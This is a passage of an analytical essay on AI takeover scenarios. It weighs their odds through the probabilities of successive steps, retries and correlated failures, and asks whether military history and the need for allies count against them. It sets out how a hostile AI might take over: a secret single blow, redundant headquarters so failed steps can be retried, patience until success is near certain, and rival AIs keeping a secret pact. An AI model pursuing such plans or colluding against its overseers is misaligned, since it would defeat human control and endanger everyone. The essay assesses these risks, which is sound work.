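Long scenarios can seem unlikely simply because so much has to go right. The calculation is the same as for an attack on several submarines, so ten independent steps at 90% each all succeed only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The same method can be used against state-led plans. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list seven things that an American national project would have to get right:

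- keep its lead over other countries
- keep advanced AI out of terrorists' hands
- avoid war
- overcome any limits of hardware and software
- keep control of its AI
- turn its lead in AI into a decisive advantage
- avoid a seizure of power at home

They assign no probabilities. If each had a 90% chance, the project would succeed 48% of the time.

Retries greatly improve a campaign's odds. If each step has a 90% chance of success, a ten-step campaign without retries succeeds 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). With one independent retry at each step, a step fails only when both attempts fail, so its chance of success rises to 99% (1 − 0.1²) and the whole campaign succeeds 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). A secret blow with only four steps at 90% succeeds 66% of the time (0.9⁴), which is better than the campaign without retries but worse than the campaign with them. The secret blow may allow no retry, since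 a failed attempt would reveal the attacker. Karnofsky's AIs could get their retries by having several headquarters, so that losing one would not end the campaign.

However, the steps may not be independent, because they can succeed or fail for the same reason. If there is a 90% chance that an AI is clever enough for every step and a 10% chance that it will fail at all of them, a ten-step plan succeeds 90% of the time, not the 35% that independence would imply. At the other extreme, if no two steps ever failed together, exactly one of the ten would always fail and the plan would never succeed. So if each step has a 90% chance of success, the whole plan's chance could be anywhere from 0 to 90%.

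Retries are rarely independent, because a failed attempt may warn people, or the flaw that caused the failure may still be there. If the first attempt at each step has a 90% chance of success and the second only 50%, each step succeeds 95% of the time and all ten succeed about 60% of the time.

The attacker can also choose when to begin. An AI that waited until each of its four steps was 99% likely to work would succeed 96% of the time, which is why MIRI expects it to be patient. But the AI could misjudge its chances, particularly if it can't test the plan, and waiting gives people more time to find the AI or build a competitor.

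A scenario describes one route out of many. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in *AI 2027* might give a tiny number. That would show that events are unlikely to follow that exact story, but it would be much weaker evidence against AI taking over in some other way.

### Does the history of war count against the campaigns?

The view that integrated systems win wars is a strong argument against expecting a state to win with one new weapon. It is a weaker argument against Yudkowsky's scenario of a single blow, because theories such as Biddle's describe armies that fight back, and the victims in Yudkowsky's scenario never do. Better objections are that the AI can't test its weapon and still needs an economy afterwards.

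The criticism hardly applies to Karnofsky's argument, because he already accepts its premise. His AIs need money, secure bases, factories, weapons and allies, and he spends most of his appendix on how they might get them. *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book both describe deadly weapons, but in each the AI gains most of its power in other ways. In *AI 2027*, the AIs already run the factories and the armed forces when they attack. They would control the robots even if they had no biological weapon, so they don't need it to win.

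History is more useful for judging how long each part of such a campaign would take and whether people would notice. Given Weisiger's points about industrial losses and prepared defences, an AI without its own factories would have a reason to avoid open war until people had built factories for it, as they do in *AI 2027*.

The need for allies is a more serious weakness. Human helpers would have their own aims, as the Tlaxcalans did, and some might change sides or report what they knew. AIs from rival companies might not cooperate with one another. The takeover in *AI 2027* depends on the American and Chinese systems making and keeping a secret agreement, although each could gain by exposing the other.

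A campaign also gives people time to respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants faced a "robot insurgency", with AI in control of robots, drones, and water and power systems. The participants' priorities were to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks quickly, make infrastructure more resilient, and have a detailed plan before any crisis. These measures would help most against an enemy that needs months to win, and very little if a single attack killed everyone in a day.

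None of this applies to *Gradual Disempowerment*, which describes a scenario with no attacker to resist. To prevent that scenario, governments would have to pass laws about who may make which decisions, and do so while people still had enough influence to insist on them.
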